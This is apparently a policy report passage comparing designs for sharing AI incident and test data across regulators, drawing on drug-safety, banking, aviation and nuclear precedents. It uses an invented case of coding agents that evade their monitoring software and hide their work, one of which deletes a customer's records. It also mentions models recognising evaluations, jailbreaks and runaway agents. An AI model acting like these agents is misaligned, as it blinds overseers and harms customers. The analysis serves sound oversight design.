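*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) recommends starting with compulsory reports of a few narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary reports of lesser ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also recommends starting with a narrow definition, because an overly broad one can bury important reports under trivial ones. The two recommendations are not fully independent, since three of the first paper's four authors also worked on the second. California then passed a narrow law, which did not cover the attack on Hugging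 Face. A narrow definition gives regulators consistent data, but only about dangers that legislators had already thought of.

Many countries have no reporting rule written for AI and rely on older ones. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that these older rules still apply only to the kinds of events they were written to cover. An AI failure that involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment may not have to be reported to anyone, however serious it is. The survey found 27 rules in force on reporting serious incidents, and 19 of them state no penalty for failing to report.

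AI incident counts, like drug reports, need to be read against a measure of use, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out. If one model has 30 incidents in 3 billion conversations and another has 10 in 100 million, the second has ten times as many incidents per conversation. AI regulators may find usage data easier to get than drug regulators do, since Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the major commercial providers already meter how much customers use their models. But developers may resist sharing these commercially sensitive figures, and nobody can meter a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers.

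### Tests that go out of date

The Basel Committee's figures are old by the time they are published, but the banks they describe have changed little. AI models are replaced faster. In March 2025, Bommasani and colleagues named Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 as examples of the most capable models, and both companies have since released several newer generations. If a panel took two years to negotiate access to test results, it would receive results for models that few people still used.

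It is also hard to say what an AI test result measures. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. Two institutes could therefore correctly report 10% and 65% for the same model. Ansari describes how repeated attempts, longer reasoning and extra tools can increase what a model can do after training. By this account, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers once might need only 10^24 in one that tries repeatedly.

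A good template could handle much of this by recording the model version, the number of attempts, the tools and the safeguards. Institutes could also repeat some old tests on new models, much as the Basel Committee follows a fixed set of banks.

A template cannot help if the model behaves differently during the test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites research in which models recognized evaluations with up to 80% accuracy. Uranium, by contrast, weighs the same whether or not an inspector is watching. Rost adds that an inspector can measure uranium without being able to build a bomb, but a tester may need to match a model's skill to find out what it can do.

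Rost's main objection to copying the IAEA is that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. This is a good objection to a treaty that limits what models may do, but Rost overstates the contrast with nuclear inspection. The IAEA cannot prove that a country has no hidden uranium either. An assessment body also has an easier job than an inspectorate, because it can report that testers did not find an ability and how hard they looked for it.

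Developers can also train for a test they have seen, as banks trimmed their balance sheets for the reporting date. One remedy is to keep the questions secret. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of AI developers, customers and regulators. In the simulation, secret questions brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most tests but moved them further from it on a few. The paper treats these results as a source of ideas rather than evidence about real companies, but they suggest that a regulator should not assume a test is good because it is secret.

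### Findings that stay dangerous without a name

Anonymising a drug report can make it safe to share, but a transcript in which a model explains how to grow a dangerous virus remains dangerous after anonymisation because it still contains the instructions.

Bommasani and colleagues distinguish between general risks, which governments can usually publish, and specific flaws, which they should disclose carefully after warning those who can fix them. For example, a panel could write that a common trick had defeated the safeguards of three out of five models, without describing the trick. Readers would have to trust the panel, as they trust the IAEA when it publishes a conclusion and withholds the evidence.

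Withholding dangerous details also carries a risk. Bommasani and colleagues note that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's refusals, often works on other companies' models too. If one developer reports a jailbreak and the regulator keeps the report confidential, the other developers stay exposed to it. The strongest argument for sharing such details is that defenders need them and attackers may find the same flaw anyway.

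This has some historical support. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes work by Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies catastrophic risks, on how Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. If secrets leaked from that project, they would probably also leak from a store of AI flaws shared among dozens of governments. But this is also a reason not to create such a store. Warning the five companies that can fix a flaw is much safer than putting it in a shared database.

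Existing bodies have only partial answers. Uppsala contacts a drug's manufacturer before publishing a concern, much as software researchers tell a developer about a flaw before publishing it. Assessors could also read dangerous transcripts on site, as IAEA inspectors do with sensitive drawings, though a panel of 40 part-time scientists would struggle to visit every laboratory. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists work that still needs doing, including finding ways to share information about incidents without exposing companies' secrets, and suggests a dedicated centre to run the exchange.

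Fixing a flaw does not always end the danger. A company can update a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. A report about the flaw may stay sensitive for as long as anyone uses those copies. In this respect it resembles the layout of a nuclear plant more than a bank's old accounts.

### Two governments with most of the developers

The eight developers that Bommasani and colleagues named as examples in 2025 were all American (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) or Chinese (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent). The bank data hub draws on 11 jurisdictions and would still give the others a useful picture if one left, but an AI pool without the United States or China would miss a large part of what it was meant to cover.

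Consent is simpler with fewer suppliers. If each authority approves 95% of requests, as in the bank hub example, two authorities would both approve about 90% of requests, while 11 would all approve only 57%. But these two have much stronger reasons to refuse, because a test that shows scientists how well a model can hack also gives a rival government military intelligence.

The classic warning is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for an international body to control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study included in Hatz's review, conclude that the Soviets saw the plan as a way to lock in America's lead. In their account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. They expect no similar deal on AI until the major powers agree on what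 a stable balance would look like.

Even friendly governments may lose interest in cooperating. Rost says the United States has withdrawn from joint testing commitments in the network of AI safety institutes and calls the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal".

Rivals have shared safety knowledge before, though. Hatz describes research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding on American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China over nuclear safety. Ding found that simple safety technologies were easier to share than complex ones, which required close technical work and a lot of trust because each side risked exposing its own secrets. By that reasoning, the two governments could exchange a short warning about a runaway agent long before they would exchange test results.

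The evidence is also less geographically concentrated than the companies are. An American developer that sells in Europe must also report to the EU's AI Office, so the US government does not control every copy. This is probably the best reply to the worry about rivalry, but it has limits. The most strategic evidence concerns models that companies use only internally, which Europe's rules may not cover. According to Rost, American pressure for lighter regulation has also influenced how the EU implements its AI Act.

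### Which analogy to trust

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The same objections to the comparison often appear in these works: software is harder to track than uranium, AI changes faster than institutions can, private companies do most AI development, and nothing like Hiroshima has persuaded governments that they face a common danger. Many conclude against copying any single existing institution.

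Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison because it gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, draws attention to failures such as the Baruch Plan, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. Hatz also counts it as a benefit when researchers learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, but almost any analogy would be useful by that standard. The sample leaves out works that made no recommendations or did not engage closely with a nuclear case, so it leans towards authors who found the comparison worth pursuing.

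*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2025 proposal, makes a more direct case for an international inspectorate. It answers the objection that software is intangible by pointing to the equipment needed to make it. If growth continued, the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 5 gigawatts of power and use the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would be hard to hide. The proposal answers the objection that governments disagree about the risks by arguing that testing would produce the evidence to settle the matter. It also argues that an AI agency could start small, as nuclear safeguards did with research and small power reactors before expanding.

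The argument about equipment is strong for verifying a limit on training. It is much less useful to an assessment body, because a count of chips would not show what went wrong after a model's release. Ansari's work also weakens the argument, since capability increasingly depends on how people run a model after training.

Ansari thinks arms control is a suitable model for overseeing large computing facilities, but looks elsewhere for ways to monitor millions of everyday uses of AI. None of the three models in the table fits exactly, and the last column gives the main problem with each.

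| Model | What Ansari would borrow | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-money-laundering rules | Companies check who their customers are and report suspicious activity, and regulators adjust the thresholds over time | A downloaded model has no company between it and the user |
| Drug-safety monitoring | Regulators run the reporting system and watch the product in real use | Users can retrain a model and change its behaviour, so two people may not be using the same product |
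| Aviation safety | Reporting is separate from legal blame, and investigators are separate from airlines and regulators | A crash leaves wreckage, but the only trace of an AI failure may be in the developer's own logs |

The drug, bank and nuclear systems all depend on companies that mostly cooperate. Ansari rated 20 ways of overseeing AI in use and found none adequate against a capable government determined to evade them. Arms control is still the better guide for checking whether governments keep their promises to one another.

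AI assessment can learn the most about incident reporting from aviation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies nine American industries with serious safety risks. It cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife get reported, with information coming from at least ten systems besides the main one. The reporting rate for drug reactions is much lower, but a wildlife collision is easier to recognise than a drug reaction or a model that misleads its developer.

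Wei and Heim also found that reporting systems rarely succeed at both learning from accidents and punishing those responsible, because people who fear a fine stop volunteering information. They suggest separate systems for the two jobs. California has an incident office and an attorney general, but either may pass incident reports to other agencies. The state says a lawsuit against OpenAI includes what the company told the attorney general's office about its runaway agents, which could make other developers less willing to volunteer information.

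## One AI incident under four sharing designs

An invented case helps compare the existing arrangements. In March 2027, a developer in California finds that a coding agent used by its own engineers has been hiding part of its work from the company's monitoring software. Nobody is hurt, but the company concludes that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, so it must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Three weeks later, a developer in Paris tells the EU's AI Office that one of its agents has deleted a shipping company's records. Its investigators find that this agent had also been hiding from monitoring software.

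Both developers bought the software from the same supplier, and both agents found the same weakness in it. Neither developer knows about the other's report. Several other companies use the software and have noticed nothing.

The two reports look different because California's is about deception and the EU's is about damage to property. The EU has a report only because the agent did damage, so if the Paris company had caught its agent a day earlier, the AI Office might have received nothing. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that California's clause on deceiving the developer was the only trigger in the two laws that works before anyone has confirmed harm.

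An assessment body that saw neither report could only make general statements. When the UN panel released its preliminary report in July 2026, Bengio spoke of "growing evidence of deceptive AI behavior", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A sharing design is not much use to the panel unless it lets the panel be more specific than that.

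### A pooled case database

If AI regulators had their own VigiBase, both authorities would remove the developers' names, record the facts on a common template and send the result to a shared database. Neither authority clearly has the power to do this today, so both legislatures would have to name the database in law, as the EU's drug law names WHO.

Officials in every member country could then search the pool, but the form would determine whether they noticed the match. A search by type of harm would find the Paris report under property damage but miss the Californian one, which involved no harm. A search by cause would find both, provided the form asked about the cause and the developers knew it. The European Commission's form at first asks only what went wrong and the likely cause, as Sidhu and colleagues note, and leaves the root cause to the final report, which could arrive months later.

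Statistics would not help much. If the pool held 60 reports, of which 6 named this supplier's software and 4 described an agent evading its monitoring, chance would produce about 0.4 reports with both features. The two reports that have both are five times that number, but the usual drug-safety formula gives a lower bound of about −1.1, well short of a signal. A person who read all 60 reports could spot the pair in an afternoon.

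The assessment body could report, for example, that two authorities had described agents that evaded monitoring software from the same supplier. It could not say whether the agents used the same method, because the pool would hold only coded fields, not the developers' investigations.

### Exchange on request

Under an arrangement like IOSCO's, the AI Office would write to California, describe the Paris case and list the records it wanted. California would need a new power to answer, while the AI Office might be able to share its own file under Article 78 of the EU's AI Act.

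But the AI Office has no reason to write to California, because it does not know that the state has a report. It might find out by chance. If the software supplier were based in San Francisco, European investigators might ask the state for help getting the supplier's records, and the official who read the request might remember the earlier case. California might also send a tip without being asked. In either case, two small teams would then read full case files, which hold far more information than a pool's coded fields.

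The assessment body would learn nothing from this success, because the files would stay with the regulators for use in their own cases. The body could publish little more than "AI regulators made 14 requests to one another in 2027."

### A closed hub

A hub like the one for bank data would receive both reports in full, with the companies' names. The members would need legal gateways and an agreement on secrecy, and each would first have to show the others that it could protect their files. The EU would want to know, for instance, whether a European file could reach California's attorney general, who is already suing one developer.

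A few analysts at the hub would read everything, so one of them would almost certainly notice the match. They would tell both authorities, and probably the other members, whose own developers might use the same software. If the only aim were to prevent a third incident, few designs would work better than a hub.

An outside assessment body would get much less. Under the bank hub's rules, it would receive only aggregate reports that every member had approved. It might be able to publish only "Members have discussed weaknesses in the monitoring of AI agents", which is vaguer than what Bengio has already said in public.

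### An international inspectorate

A treaty would let inspectors visit both developers, read the logs and question the engineers without waiting for a report. Each country would need a law requiring its companies to let the inspectors in. The inspectors' headquarters would see the results from both visits and could test whether the agents had used the same weakness.

Inspectors could also visit the supplier's other customers. The other designs rely on developers to notice and report a problem, so they would miss an agent that had successfully hidden for a year. An inspectorate might be able to publish this: "Inspectors confirmed that agents at two developers evaded the same monitoring software, and found signs of the same problem at a third." If a government blocked a visit, the inspectorate could publish that too.

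However, the United States would have to agree to let foreign inspectors read its companies' logs. Even if it did, both agents would probably be obsolete before the treaty took effect.

| Design | Legal change needed | Detail available | Damage from a leak | Usefulness to an assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled database | A gateway in each jurisdiction that names the pool | Coded fields without developers' names | Moderate, since insiders might recognise a company | Good for patterns, weak on causes |
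| Exchange on request | A power to answer foreign regulators | Full files, but only on cases someone asks about | Low, since few people hold each file | Almost none |
| Closed hub | Gateways and a secrecy agreement | Full files on named companies | Severe, since one store holds every member's files | High if members allow publication, otherwise low |
| Inspectorate | A treaty and new national laws | Logs, interviews and incidents nobody reported | Severe, since the files could show attackers how defences work | Highest, if governments ever agree to it |

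The hub looks like the best starting point, because it has the evidence and its main fault is a publication rule that members could change. It would still have blind spots. Gomez and colleagues studied ten cases, including a cluster of Russian influence campaigns that intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors had identified from outside the AI companies. They concluded that even someone with a perfect view of all the developers' data would not have found that pattern there.

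### Building it in stages

Regulators could build a better version of the hub in steps, starting with the ones that expose the least:

1. Regulators agree on a common template and use it for their own files.
2. Each authority passes a confidentiality check before it joins.
3. Members send a small analysis team an index card for each incident, with the coded fields but no developer's name. The full file stays with the home authority.
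4. When cards match, the team asks to read the files, and each home authority decides whether to agree.
5. The team publishes its findings. The authorities that supplied the files may remove secrets but may not rewrite the conclusions.

OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* already provides a draft of the template. It sets out 29 criteria and lets countries tailor their answers to their own laws. That flexibility will attract governments, but the field for causes should be the same everywhere, because that field would connect the two cards in this case. Gomez and colleagues group incidents that share a technical, capability or contextual cause within a set period, and EU rules already require financial firms to combine related computer failures in a similar way. Sidhu and colleagues mention another useful option, marking each date as known, estimated or unknown. The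 Paris developer may know to the minute when the records vanished but only roughly when the agent began hiding.

Starting with one kind of incident would be sensible. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) draws on experience of building the AI Incident Database and advises governments to begin with AI security incidents. An agent that hides from its monitors would probably count as one.

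Regulators can adopt a form with little or no new law, but sharing index cards would require California and the EU each to pass an amendment naming the team, because even a card without a name contains confidential information. Letting the team read a file in Sacramento would be safer than copying it to another country, but it would still be a disclosure and would need the same gateway. Until the law changed, the team would have to work from what authorities publish, such as the yearly totals that California will start producing in 2027.

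The use limitation should allow assessment but forbid enforcement, so that developers don't write less helpful reports for fear of foreign fines. Each home authority could still enforce its own law with its own file, so the limitation would not give anyone immunity. India has chosen a similar approach for its national AI incident database, where reporting carries no threat of penalty, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

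About ten full-time analysts should be enough while incidents number in the dozens. They would need security clearance and should not work for or own shares in an AI company. Members of the UN panel would see the team's findings but not the files.

The publication rule will cause the most argument. Each supplying authority might get 14 days to mark any words that would expose a trade secret, a person or an unfixed flaw. The published text would show where the team made each cut and why. An authority could still pass off an embarrassing fact as a trade secret, so someone outside the team should settle disputes, and the team should publish how many cuts each authority requested.

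*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) would have given governments more power. Morse, Trager and Lall suggested a council of 40 countries that could amend the panel's yearly report by a two-thirds vote (27 countries if all of them vote). Any member could also add a dissenting footnote. They argue that governments will take a report more seriously if they helped shape it. That is a reasonable trade when the evidence is public, because readers can compare the final wording with the sources. If the evidence is secret, readers can't tell which sentences the council changed. Dissenting footnotes don't cause this problem, so the staged design could allow them.

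In the invented case, the team would within weeks have two cards naming the same software. It would ask for both files, confirm the match and tell the two authorities, which could immediately warn the supplier and its customers. The team should not run the emergency response itself. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the developers' industry body, warns that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response serve different purposes, and that mixing them up produces mechanisms that work badly. The warning is sound, even though companies have an interest in keeping reporting duties narrow.

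The team could later publish a statement such as "Agents at two developers evaded the same commercial monitoring software by the same method, and one of the agents destroyed a customer's data. The team read both developers' investigations. It does not know how many other agents have done the same." California could ask the team to delay publication until the supplier had fixed the flaw, but it could not soften the wording, for example by changing "evaded" to "experienced a logging issue with".

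With so few incidents, a monthly phone call between regulators may well be enough for the matching, at almost no cost. But officials would need the same legal power to discuss the files by phone, and an assessment body cannot cite a phone call.

### What others have proposed

Many published proposals are more ambitious and involve some form of inspectorate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reports that academics, companies, governments, the Pope and UN Secretary-General António Guterres all suggested an IAEA for AI in mid-2023, though nobody had a substantive plan at the time. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a later proposal by Robinson for a UN-convened agency, with immediate US-China talks and a first version in place by 2028. The paper also discusses penalties for serious or repeated violations, including export controls and loss of access to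 shared computing power. It warns that diplomacy may be too slow for AI and that companies could capture the agency.

A different plan, for an International AI Organisation, draws on the bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. Those bodies mostly check how well governments supervise their industries and leave individual airlines and banks to national regulators. An AI version would be cheaper to run than an inspectorate and would resemble the confidentiality check in the staged design, but with a broader scope.

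Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) reports that Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control. This is a serious objection to a body that decides who may have powerful AI, but it matters less for one that compares incident reports. Still, nobody will file a report on a model that has spread to where its developer can't see it.

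*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which records the views of a workshop, comes closer to the staged design. Participants liked the idea of a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which draws together results from many independent climate models, but expected it to struggle because AI developers have commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down their systems' risks. The paper points to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists because companies hesitated to give data directly to regulators, and calls for a neutral store of information about AI risks. *AI Security Priorities* makes a similar proposal and adds that companies will keep taking part only if they can see clear governance and some benefit to themselves. Both plans are meant to help companies warn one another quickly, and an assessment body would still need permission to use the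 information collected.

Governments have begun to discuss a broader approach. At a summit in Barbados on November 23, 2026, Guterres asked UN members to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wants independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The case of the agent that hid without harming anyone is arguably a near miss, so the EU would have to widen its definition to follow his advice. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to persuade members to agree.

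Voluntary promises are easier to obtain. According to the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), issued two weeks before the summit, no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed a related Paris Call promising shutdown mechanisms, but that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it lacked effective enforcement. In the invented case, a promise to shut an agent down would not have helped either developer until someone noticed what the agent was doing.

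### Who could host it, and who would pay

The UN is the obvious host for the files because nearly every country belongs to it. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Guterres said the UN has the legitimacy to lead, but admitted that institutions from its era are "today not adequately equipped" for the shift of power to a few companies. The UN's scientific panel would be a poor place to keep the files, however, because its independence is disputed.

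Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, note that the panel names its funders: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. But the panel does not disclose the amounts or conditions of this funding, and it has published no declarations of its members' interests. They add that the panel criticises developers for assessing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers. They say that none of this proves capture. Dignum is not an opponent of the idea of such a panel, having served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating one.

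The panel's position inside the UN is also awkward. Oweke wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the panel's secretariat. But Tucker and colleagues say that the office does run it and has its own policy agenda. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the companies it assesses, and that the UN has acknowledged conflicts of interest. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, when the General Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert whom Russia had nominated.

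Some of this is easy to fix. Tucker and colleagues want full declarations of interest, a standing committee that can make members step aside, pooled funding and a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat. The European Medicines Agency already publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. These measures would improve the panel's reports, but it would still be unwise to show one company's incident files to a panel member who works for a competitor.

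The OECD has a template and experienced staff, but China is not a member. The network of AI safety institutes has people who understand the evidence, but no treaty protects what they share.

A small foundation modelled on the Uppsala Monitoring Centre is probably the best option. It could work under an agreement with the UN, and national laws could name it as a recipient. The UN panel would get its findings and decide how much weight to give them. The foundation could start with the EU and a few other willing authorities, but that would leave a large gap in its coverage. The Californian agent in the invented case was for internal use, which Europe's rules may not cover. The foundation might then receive only the Paris card and have nothing to compare it with.

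Money should be a smaller problem than access. If ten analysts cost $300,000 each a year, including secure offices, the foundation would need $3 million a year, or $250,000 from each of 12 authorities. The UN is unlikely to provide it. Under the resolution that created the panel, support is to come from "within existing resources". When a journalist asked at a press conference how an organisation that was running out of money could manage that, Guterres said he had no doubt the funding could be found.

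Uppsala charges for data extracts, but a foundation with data on so few companies could not safely sell them. Fees from developers would raise the same doubts as the panel's donors do. Fixed contributions from the member authorities would raise fewer doubts, although a large member could still withhold its contribution after a finding it disliked. The foundation should therefore keep at least a year's costs in reserve.
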